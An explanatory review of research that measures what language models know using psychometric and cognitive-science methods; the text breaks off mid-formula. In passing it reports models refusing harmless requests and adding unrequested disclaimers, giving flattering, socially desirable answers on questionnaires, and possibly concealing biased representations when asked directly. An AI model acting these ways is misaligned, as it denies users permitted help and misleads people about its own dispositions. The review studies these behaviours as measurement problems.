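# Measuring what language models know with the methods of psychometrics and cognitive science

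## Why researchers test language models as they test people

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a large artificial neural network on huge amounts of text instead of programming knowledge into it. What the network learns is spread over billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like a list of facts.

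Researchers have begun to borrow methods from psychometrics and cognitive science to find out what a language model knows and how that knowledge is organized. Psychometrics measures psychological properties that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or extraversion. Cognitive science studies the mind, often by giving people controlled tasks and inferring what produced their responses. *Machine Psychology* (2023) proposed its title as the name for doing this with language models. Researchers study how a model's outputs depend on its inputs to learn about its mechanisms without inspecting them.

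Asking a language model about itself is easier than testing it. A self-report (a model's own statement about its traits, preferences, knowledge or internal states) takes only one question to get and is written in fluent prose. Its value as evidence depends partly on how models produce answers in general.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model's input is called the prompt. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bank", for example, comes to carry information about whether the earlier text was about rivers or loans. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has 32 layers, each with 32 components that bring in this information from earlier tokens, according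 to Ananthaswamy's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*. The vectors at each layer are called the model's hidden states.

From the last vector in the final layer the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and at a high one it spreads across more tokens. The software then draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Because each answer is one of many that could have been drawn, a model that replies "yes" may reply "no" to the same prompt a minute later. A researcher therefore has to ask repeatedly or read the probabilities directly.

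A base model has only learned to predict text. Most people never use one, because developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, often by having people rate its answers and reinforcing the kinds they rate highly. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, warns that the resulting instruction-tuned model may respond quite differently from its base model and have biases of its own. The same training also shapes an assistant's self-reports, which are what it writes when someone asks what it is like.

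### What an outside researcher can see

With an open-weight model, whose weights are published, a researcher can see every step described above: the full probability distribution, the hidden states, and how the output changes when someone alters those states. A closed model runs on its owner's servers, and outsiders see only the text that goes in and comes out. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what may sit in between: hidden instructions that the company puts before the user's prompt, filters, web search, and unseen stretches of reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which part of the behaviour comes from the model itself. The product can also change without notice. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and on one test, telling whether a number is prime, performance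 shifted by as much as 60% between versions.

Some companies let programmers request the probabilities of the top few tokens, but this access has been shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI returned probabilities for up to 20 tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, none with GPT-5, and at most five with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found no leading commercial model that exposes its hidden states.

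Researchers can't rely on asking a language model to state its probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model has no direct access to its own output distribution, so the probabilities it states may not match the ones it computed.

### Why psychologists came to distrust self-report

Psychologists have also doubted people's explanations of their own behaviour for decades. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence on how people explain their responses and concluded that they may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. Subjects were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them, sometimes unaware of their response, and sometimes unaware that the stimulus had affected the response. For example, a shopper might choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings because of its position, then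 praise the fabric. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, the shopper is sincere, because people report their everyday theories about what causes a choice as if they had observed the cause.

Nisbett and Wilson made a narrower claim than they are often credited with. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* reminds sceptics that they doubted what people say about *why* they act, but accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they currently feel. Even the narrower claim met with criticism. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review selective and argued that their data could not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to respond as they think the experimenter wants.

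One part of the 1977 argument still sets the standard of proof. An accurate report does not by itself show that people have access to their own mental processes, because they could have inferred the right answer. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* treats this as a central difficulty for any experiment on introspection and concedes that inference is hard to rule out completely. The difficulty is presumably worse for language models, because their training data may include a great deal of text about language models from which they could infer the answer.

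Researchers usually get around this problem by measuring something other than people's explanations. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic example in which people react faster to the statement "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". Although the participants only responded to sentences, psychologists inferred from the delay that the mind links singing directly to canaries but flying to birds, so the second statement takes two steps. In other tasks, people choose which two of three items are most alike, and researchers use many such choices to work out how a whole set of concepts is arranged.

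### Construct, reliability and construct validity

Inferences of this kind go wrong in a few standard ways, and psychometrics has names for the properties a good test needs. A driving test, for example, is meant to measure whether a learner can drive safely. That ability is the construct, the unobserved property that the test's designers want to measure. If the whole test is a written paper on road signs, and a learner gets about the same mark on Monday and on Thursday, on either of two versions of the paper, the test has high reliability, which means that its results stay consistent across occasions, items and wordings.

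Even if a written test on road signs gives consistent marks, the licensing office may learn almost nothing from it about who will brake in time. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property its designers say it measures, and the written test has little of it as a test of safe driving. A valid test does need consistent marks, because marks that vary at random can't measure anything. A learner who ticks the first box whenever in doubt adds response bias, a tendency to pick one label or position whatever the item says. A learner who had memorised the answer key would get full marks every time. Language models are often in that position, because their training text may include the published test.

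### The case for treating models as subjects

Ku and colleagues start from the fact that computer scientists have created systems they do not understand, and that outsiders can study many of the leading ones only through their behaviour. Tom Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist and one of Ku's co-authors, told Ananthaswamy that cognitive scientists had spent 70 years "trying to make sense of a complex system based just on its behavior".

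The paper uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to organise the tools that the field built up in that time. Marr argued in 1982 that an information-processing system can be understood at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out.

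The computational level is unusually accessible for a language model because people wrote its training objective, which is to predict the next token. Researchers predicted from this objective alone that models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness should make no difference. As predicted, GPT-4, released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the method of predicting where a system should fail from what it was trained to do doesn't depend on these scores.

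Psychologists' experiments mostly study the algorithmic level. In one that Ananthaswamy describes, Declan Campbell, Griffiths and others gave visual search tasks to four models of the GPT-4o generation that accept images. The models easily found a green dot among red dots, however many red dots there were. Finding a green L among green Ts and red Ls, all of which share a feature with the target, got rapidly harder as more letters were added. People search such a display item by item, which is slow but accurate. When an experimenter rushes them, their accuracy drops sharply, as the models' did. The researchers inferred that the models process the whole image at once, and that features shared by several objects then interfere with one another. They based this inference mainly on error rates, supported by what engineers already know about the models' design.

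Another of Ku and colleagues' examples is more open to dispute. When someone asked GPT-4 outright whether women are poor at management, it answered cautiously and advised against stereotyping. When it had to assign words to either "Julia" or "Ben", it often gave Julia *home*, *parent* and *wedding*, and Ben *office*, *management* and *salary*. Ku and colleagues argue that training teaches models to conceal their true representations, which indirect tasks can then expose. The experiment shows that the two ways of asking give different answers, but it doesn't by itself show that the word pairs are the model's true representation, because a model that must divide these words between these two names has little except the stereotype to go on.

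At the implementation level, researchers intervene on a model's components, for instance by switching some off to see which abilities disappear. Ku and colleagues welcome this work but doubt that it is enough on its own, because many functions probably depend on activity across large populations of units rather than on a small circuit.

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, put the case more generally. Psychologists developed their behavioural methods for minds whose neural workings they could not reach, so the methods do not require a human subject. Yax and Palminteri describe the inference in Bayesian terms, as the updating of hypotheses in the light of data, and they let the prior depend on how a model takes in a task. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule reads:

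$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

In the visual search case, let $H_1$ be that the model processes all the items at once and $H_2$ that it processes them one by one. If the collapse in accuracy had an 80% chance under $H_1$ and a 20% chance under $H_2$ (invented figures), observing it would multiply the odds of $H_1$ over $H_2$ by four. If the collapse were equally likely under both hypotheses, observing it would not change the odds, however many times the experiment was repeated.

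### The case for looking inside, and a reply

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* uses the same rule to object that behaviour rarely separates the hypotheses well enough. Decades of research on people have narrowed down which mental strategies are plausible and how attention, motivation and memory limits affect performance, so a well-designed task can decide between explanations. For language models, the priors are weak and side factors such as prompt formatting are poorly understood, so many different explanations predict the same behaviour. The paper argues that researchers should turn to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network, because evidence from a model's internals can distinguish between explanations when behaviour cannot. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) adds that two systems can produce similar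 outputs through different internal computations, so a match with human behaviour can overstate how much they have in common.

However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which favours interpretability, rated four common families of interpretability methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and found that none met all three standards.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make a deeper complaint, mainly about probes, which are small separate classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. To test whether a model represents truth, researchers feed it statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", record the hidden states, and train a probe to label the statements true or false from those states alone. If the probe labels new statements correctly, researchers conclude that the model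 represents truth. But in most collections of statements, the true ones are also the ones that experts widely believe, so the probe could be detecting either truth or expert belief. Some early probes trained on affirmative sentences also failed on sentences containing a negation.

Even a probe that did track truth could not show that the model *believes* anything. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing in it. Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how a model responds to find out which state it has.

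They take their parallel from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar protest in 2017. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Weakly electric fish are another example. Researchers had been stimulating these fish with electrical signals that covered the whole body. Watching the fish catch prey showed researchers that such broad signals mostly serve communication and that prey produce narrow ones. This led them to try narrow signals, which revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

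Friedman and Duede do not want interpretability research to stop, but they deny that it is the only or even the main part of understanding language models. They ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. In terms of Bayes' rule, the data must be very unlikely under the rival explanations. Advocates of looking inside models ask for the same thing. Conclusions from severe tests must be modest, because a result from one kind of situation may not hold in another.

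The claim being tested determines how much a severe test must rule out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes the cautious claim that the outputs of highly capable models are coherent enough to be predicted well by assuming an underlying state of belief, which was not necessarily true of early models. It leaves open whether the models really have beliefs. Failures need as much care as successes. Rathkopf and Millière warn in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a model may have an ability but fail a test of it because of some other factor, and that a strategy unlike the human one may still be competent. Any study that infers knowledge from answers, whatever its method, must therefore address when a pattern of responses justifies a claim about what a model represents.

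## Questionnaires: do a model's answers reflect a trait?

A personality inventory is a list of short self-descriptions, each with a rating scale. The respondent reads "I worry about things" and picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most inventories that researchers give to language models measure the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists use to describe how people differ: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The IPIP-NEO-300, a public-domain inventory, measures these traits with 300 items.

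An item is forward-keyed if agreeing with it counts towards the trait, and reverse-keyed if agreeing counts against it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the scorer flips the answers to reverse-keyed items, which on a five-point scale means replacing an answer $x$ with $6 - x$. If a calm person answers 1 to the first item and 5 to the second, the 5 becomes a 1, and their neuroticism score is 1.

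In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argued for giving such inventories to language models. They reasoned that training text carries traces of its many authors' personalities and values, and that models, "metaphorically speaking", pick up traits from it. To administer an inventory, a researcher puts an instruction, one item and the rating scale into a prompt. The researcher then either lets the model write a number or takes whichever of "1" through "5" the model rates most probable as the next token. Each item usually goes into a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

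Reliability and validity statistics require many respondents whose answers differ, but a single model tends to give much the same answers every time. Researchers can get variation by having one model play many characters or by treating each of many models as a separate respondent. Much of the disagreement about personality scores comes from this choice.

### Evidence that the scores are reliable and valid

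In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) had 18 models answer questionnaires in character. Each prompt gave the model a short biography, such as one of a person who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, and told it to answer accordingly. Combining 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items: the IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 11 tests of related properties such as aggression and creativity.

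One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's $\alpha$, which reflects how far the items of a scale rise and fall together. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an $\alpha$ of 0.81, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. A long scale can reach a high $\alpha$ even when its items correlate weakly. For example, 60 items with an average correlation of 0.1 give 0.87.

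Instruction-tuned models did well on this measure. Google's Flan-PaLM 62B averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, while the base model of the same size ranged from -0.55 to 0.67. The researchers then checked three kinds of validity. Convergent validity requires the two inventories to agree about the same trait. Their correlation averaged 0.90 for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but about zero for the base Llama 2 models. Discriminant validity requires scores for different traits to agree much less than scores for the same trait. Only five of the 18 models met the researchers' threshold, a gap of 0.40. Criterion validity requires scores to relate to the other tests as they do in people. In the larger models, for example, characters who scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression.

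Adjectives in the prompt also moved the scores in the intended direction. When the researchers asked for a trait at one of nine levels, the requested level correlated with the score at 0.80 or more in eleven of the twelve models tested. The peer-reviewed version came out in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

This is good evidence that a large instruction-tuned model can keep up a character from one inventory to another. It is much weaker evidence about the model's own traits, because each correlation was computed across characters played by one model. We can't tell from GPT-4o's 0.90 whether GPT-4o is more agreeable than Llama 2. The criteria were also questionnaires, so a model could do well on them by having learned which answers go together in people. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect something similar, that the mechanisms behind language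 understanding also help a model emulate personality.

The reliability of GPT-4o mini's answers depended heavily on the source of the variation. It was excellent when the model played Serapio-García's characters. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave the BFI to 11 models and varied parameter settings instead of characters. In that test, GPT-4o mini's $\alpha$ was about zero on every trait, because its answers to each item hardly varied. Answers across the 11 models were reliable overall, but they were almost unrelated to behaviour.

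A later study by Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reported convergent and predictive validity for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, with mixed results for Llama 2. The survey's 13 statements covered whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent will buy from Amazon again. To get variation, the researchers picked a first question at random, filled in a random answer, and had the model answer the rest with all earlier answers in view. They did this 500 times per model. GPT-4o's $\alpha$ was between 0.91 and 0.96, and its ratings of usefulness and ease accounted for 44.3% of the variation in its stated intention to buy, compared with 59.9% among 248 people.

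The ratings "predicted" answers to four more statements in the same survey, not purchases. All 13 statements are forward-keyed, so a model that tends to stay near the number it was randomly given at the start would produce a high $\alpha$ and positive relations between all three scales, even if it had no attitude towards Amazon. That tendency wouldn't explain why answers to statements on the same topic were more closely related than answers to statements on different topics, so the models probably did distinguish the topics. But without reverse-keyed statements, the survey can't show how much of the agreement between answers came from the statements' content.

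### Separating a trait from a response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items for this purpose. They treated each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent, in its default state with no character to play, and compared the models with large samples of people. Forty-six were open-weight and ten were proprietary, including Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok models that the researchers queried in April and May 2026.

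Their analysis starts from an equation for a single answer:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and -1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is $\theta_i$, the response bias is $b_i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A higher $\theta_i$ raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones. The bias shifts all of a respondent's answers in the same direction.

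Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. A respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items is then about $\theta_i + b_i$, and the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any flipping, is about $2m - \theta_i + b_i$. Solving the two equations gives an estimate of each quantity:

$$\hat{\theta}_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_{f,i} - \bar{R}_{r,i}) \qquad\qquad \hat{b}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_{f,i} + \bar{R}_{r,i}) - m$$

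Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate is $3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4.2 - 3.8) = 3.2$, close to neutral, and the bias is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4.2 + 3.8) - 3 = +1.0$. The model has agreed both that it worries and that it stays calm. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report neuroticism of 4.2, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip 3.8 and report 2.2. A person with a trait level of 4.2 and no bias would average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 1.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, so both researchers would report 4.2.

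The same equation leads to a test of what makes respondents differ from one another. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means across respondents is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{R}_f, \bar{R}_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of the bias and the trait. When respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree with "I worry about things" disagree with "I keep my cool", and the correlation is negative. When they differ mainly in bias, those who agree with one agree with the other, and it is positive.

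Meyer and colleagues ran this test on the IPIP-NEO-300, where between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, and compared the models with 20,993 people. The correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means had opposite signs in the two groups on every trait:

| Trait | People (20,993) | All models (56) | Models whose answers varied (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | -0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
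| Conscientiousness | -0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | -0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | -0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | -0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number to all 300 items. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models handle unreliably, but removing the negated items hardly changed the correlations.

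From these figures they calculated that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The formula for this share is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation in the table. For agreeableness, this gives $(1 + 0.61)/2$, or about 81%, for models and $(1 - 0.69)/2$, or about 16%, for people. Because the percentages are calculated from the correlations alone, they add no separate evidence.

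### Why high reliability can mislead

If all the items in a questionnaire are keyed in the same direction, a response bias makes the answers correlate just as a trait does. Meyer and colleagues tested how far this explains the reliability of models' answers, using 29 instruments with different proportions of reverse-keyed items. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 came from a set of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed.

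The larger the share of reverse-keyed items in an instrument, the less closely models' answers agreed after the reverse-keyed ones were flipped, with a correlation of -0.95. Instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items had an $\alpha$ of 0.85 to 0.96, which a researcher would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On instruments with equal numbers of both kinds of item, the agreement fell to about zero. People's answers also became somewhat less consistent, but the correlation was only -0.41, and their answers still agreed on the balanced instruments. The pattern among models held in all ten combinations of prompting and scoring that the researchers tried, with correlations between -0.83 and -0.95.

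This finding matters more for Li's survey, which has no reverse-keyed items, than for Serapio-García's study. The IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items, so agreeing with everything would have lowered the characters' reliability on it. Their consistent answers must have depended on what the items said, presumably because the model answered according to its idea of the character. Both results can be right, because a model may play a sociable character consistently and still have no consistent level of sociability when nobody assigns it a character.

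### Choice tasks have the same problem

The bias can remain when researchers replace ratings with choices, because the options still need labels or positions. In a lottery task, for example, the respondent chooses between a safe option and a risky one without describing itself. If the risky option is always B, a model that favours the letter B looks like a risk-taker. Researchers therefore need to make the risky option A in some problems and B in others, so that a real taste for risk leads to different letters.

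Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in the choice tasks as in the questionnaires, and on one choice task $\alpha$ fell to -0.52. Across the instruments with both kinds of item, the average bias was also larger for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30), although the risk group included questionnaires as well as choice tasks.

The evidence from tasks is weaker than the evidence from questionnaires. The main comparison included only three choice tasks. In the decisions-from-description task, the position of the risky option was confounded with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a respondent who really took more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain could look biased towards one position. In the lottery task, people saw the options in random order, while the models saw them in a fixed order.

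Even so, other research makes a label or position bias plausible. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-4 chose one option slot up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when they aggregated over all 32 versions of the prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for the letter A across 43 models, even when they randomized the order of the options.

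Didenko and colleagues also found some favourable evidence when they had 20 models choose between pairs of defensible actions that stood for opposite cultural values. The models kept roughly the same rank order across assigned roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A stable ranking is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't establish that they differ in values. Didenko and colleagues point out that if the action that counts towards a value is always in the same position, a model's preference for that position adds a constant to its score. Such a constant would also keep the ranking stable.

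### How far the conclusion reaches

Meyer and colleagues conclude in their abstract that apparent psychological profiles are "not properties of the models themselves". The evidence is strong that a profile depends on which items the researcher uses, at least for the open-weight models that made up most of the sample. It is weaker for proprietary models and on whether models have dispositions at all.

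The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight models, with an average bias across the instruments of 0.23 against 0.48. The figure for the average person was 0.09, which probably makes people look better than they are, because it comes from answers averaged over a whole sample, in which those who tend to agree cancel out those who tend to disagree. The proprietary models compared fairly well with the typical individual on the Big Five. They matched the median person's bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness, had about twice as much on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. The paper reports the proprietary results as descriptive because ten models are too few for standard inferential tests.

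It's less clear that the bias fades as models get bigger. Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlation between size and bias ranged from -0.14 to -0.25 across traits and was not significant for any of them.

The variance share is also limited because it describes only differences between models. Suppose every model had an agreeableness of exactly 4.0 and their biases differed by a tenth of a point. Bias would then account for 100% of the variation between models, even though every model was agreeable. A small trait variance may therefore mean that models have similar dispositions rather than none, perhaps because companies train them to be similar assistants.

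That possibility doesn't refute the result. The trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, whereas a pronounced trait shared by the models would have moved them towards one end. The bias estimate for a single model also doesn't depend on how much other models vary. But the clustering is ambiguous too, because a model that gives every item the same number gets a trait estimate of exactly 3, the midpoint, whatever the number is. The least capable models therefore pull the cluster towards the middle.

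The researchers warn against concluding that language models lack dispositions. Items such as "I like to go to parties" make sense only for someone with a body and a social life, so the inventories may be unsuitable for models. They also don't know what causes the bias. A tendency to please the user should push answers towards agreement, but some models were biased towards disagreement. The bias was stable within an inventory but less so between questionnaires and tasks, so a researcher can't measure it on one instrument and subtract it from the scores on another.

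### Measurement invariance

Even a model without response bias could use an inventory differently from people. Comparing its score with a person's requires measurement invariance, the condition that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, explain it with two cities. If a personality test is invariant, people in Boston and San Francisco who have the same level of a trait give answers with the same distribution. Formally, for answers $x$, trait level $w$ and group $v$:

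$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

Once the trait level is known, the group makes no further difference to the answers.

Researchers usually check this through the items' loadings, which measure how strongly each item reflects each trait. When people take a Big Five inventory, their answers to the extraversion items rise and fall together, as do their answers to the items for each of the other four traits. *Position* (2025) distinguishes strong invariance from a weaker form, metric invariance, which requires only the loadings to match. If even the loadings differ, the paper argues, either the test is flawed or personality, if models have it at all, works differently in them than in people.

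Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, an updated version of the BFI, and had each model play 100 characters. None of the three produced the five blocks in any condition. The researchers then measured how well the structure expected from people fitted the models' answers. They used the comparative fit index, on which 0.95 or more is acceptable. With a single factor for each trait, both GPT-4 (0.78 at best) and people (0.79) fell short. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower parts, as the test's designers intended, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree made the fit for people acceptable or very close to it, but for the models the calculation produced no solution.

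The reliability coefficients looked fine, with an $\alpha$ of 0.70 or more for every model, but they mean little when the structure they assume doesn't fit the data. The study also found that, on a separate 50-item inventory, all three models agreed with opposite statements more than people did on average in a sample of about a million. This was an early sign of the bias that Meyer and colleagues later measured.

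*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that invariance is too strict a test of how well a model can imitate a person, because fit and invariance are hard to achieve even between human populations of different cultures. The poor fit for people in the simplest version of Sühr's analysis gives this some support. But invariance is still needed to compare scores across groups, as someone does when they say that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person. The three models that failed Sühr's check are from 2023, so a researcher who wants to compare a newer model with people would have to repeat the check.

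### Flattering answers and a component shared by 45 questionnaires

Balanced keying can't remove social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, because it depends on what an item says. A model with this bias agrees with "I am compassionate" and disagrees with "I feel little sympathy for others". Meyer's equation counts these answers as agreeableness because they go in opposite directions on the two kinds of item. Even the small trait variance estimated with the equation may therefore come partly from social desirability bias.

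Two papers give reasons to expect such answers from language models. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that established questionnaires contain explicit cues about what they measure, so a model can recognize the construct and give the socially approved answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which social desirability bias was stronger in more capable models. If that still holds, more capable models may have less of the bias that Meyer measured and more of the kind that balanced keying misses.

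In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for tendencies that run through many questionnaires. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality and anxiety to religion and mindfulness. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores (the first component) that captures the most variation between models. If the questionnaires measured unrelated things, no combination would capture much. The first component captured 47.1% of the variation and the second 12.0%. Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 or below −0.5.

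The researchers scored each questionnaire using the pattern in the models' own answers instead of the official scoring key. The component therefore describes how models' answers vary together, and a high correlation with the mindfulness questionnaire, for example, doesn't mean that the component tracks mindfulness.

To find out what it does track, they asked the models to answer again as a typical human would. Answers then varied much less between models, with the typical variance of an item falling by about 61%. Some of the largest drops were on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, which suggests that part of the original variation came from whether models claimed such experiences at all. But variance also fell sharply on items about persistence and appearance, and an instruction to be typical would make answers more uniform in any case.

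Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis also rated 300 items on six properties, without seeing any model's answers. When all six properties were considered together, two helped explain how strongly an item was associated with the component. Items about inner life had a positive association (standardized coefficient 0.233), and items that make the respondent look good had a larger negative one (-0.406). Models at the high end thus tend to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations more readily, and flattering statements less readily. The company that made a model doesn't seem to determine its score, since GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest of all 50 (-10.34) while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

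Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in the items' associations. Some of the rest may be Meyer's response bias, because the six properties did not include the direction in which an item is keyed. Two of the items with the strongest positive associations are "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" and "I consider the people I work with to be my friends". They have little in common as descriptions of a person, but a model that agrees with most statements would agree with both.

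## Self-descriptions compared with behaviour

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes two assumptions behind psychologists' use of self-report questionnaires for people. The first is that people know themselves reasonably well and have reasons to keep their answers consistent with how they act. The second is that their scores predict real outcomes, as Big Five scores do for mortality, divorce and how far people get in their careers. Neither assumption is safe for a language model. Researchers can test the second by giving a model a questionnaire, recording what it does on suitable tasks, and correlating the results.

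### A questionnaire written for language models

A model's Big Five scores may fail to predict its behaviour because psychologists devised those traits for people. To avoid this problem, Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that models have, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with the user. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each item 30 times. Contreras then grouped the items whose answers were correlated, which yielded five traits.

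The models also replied five times to each of 20 everyday prompts, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five traits. Three AI judges rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
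|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgment) | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

A low correlation between self-reports and ratings doesn't reveal which of the two is at fault. The raters might have disagreed so much that nothing could have predicted their averages. Contreras checked this by repeatedly splitting each model's human ratings into random halves and correlating the halves. If the reliability of the self-reports is $r_{xx}$ and that of the ratings is $r_{yy}$, then even perfectly accurate self-reports would be expected to correlate with the ratings at no more than

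$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

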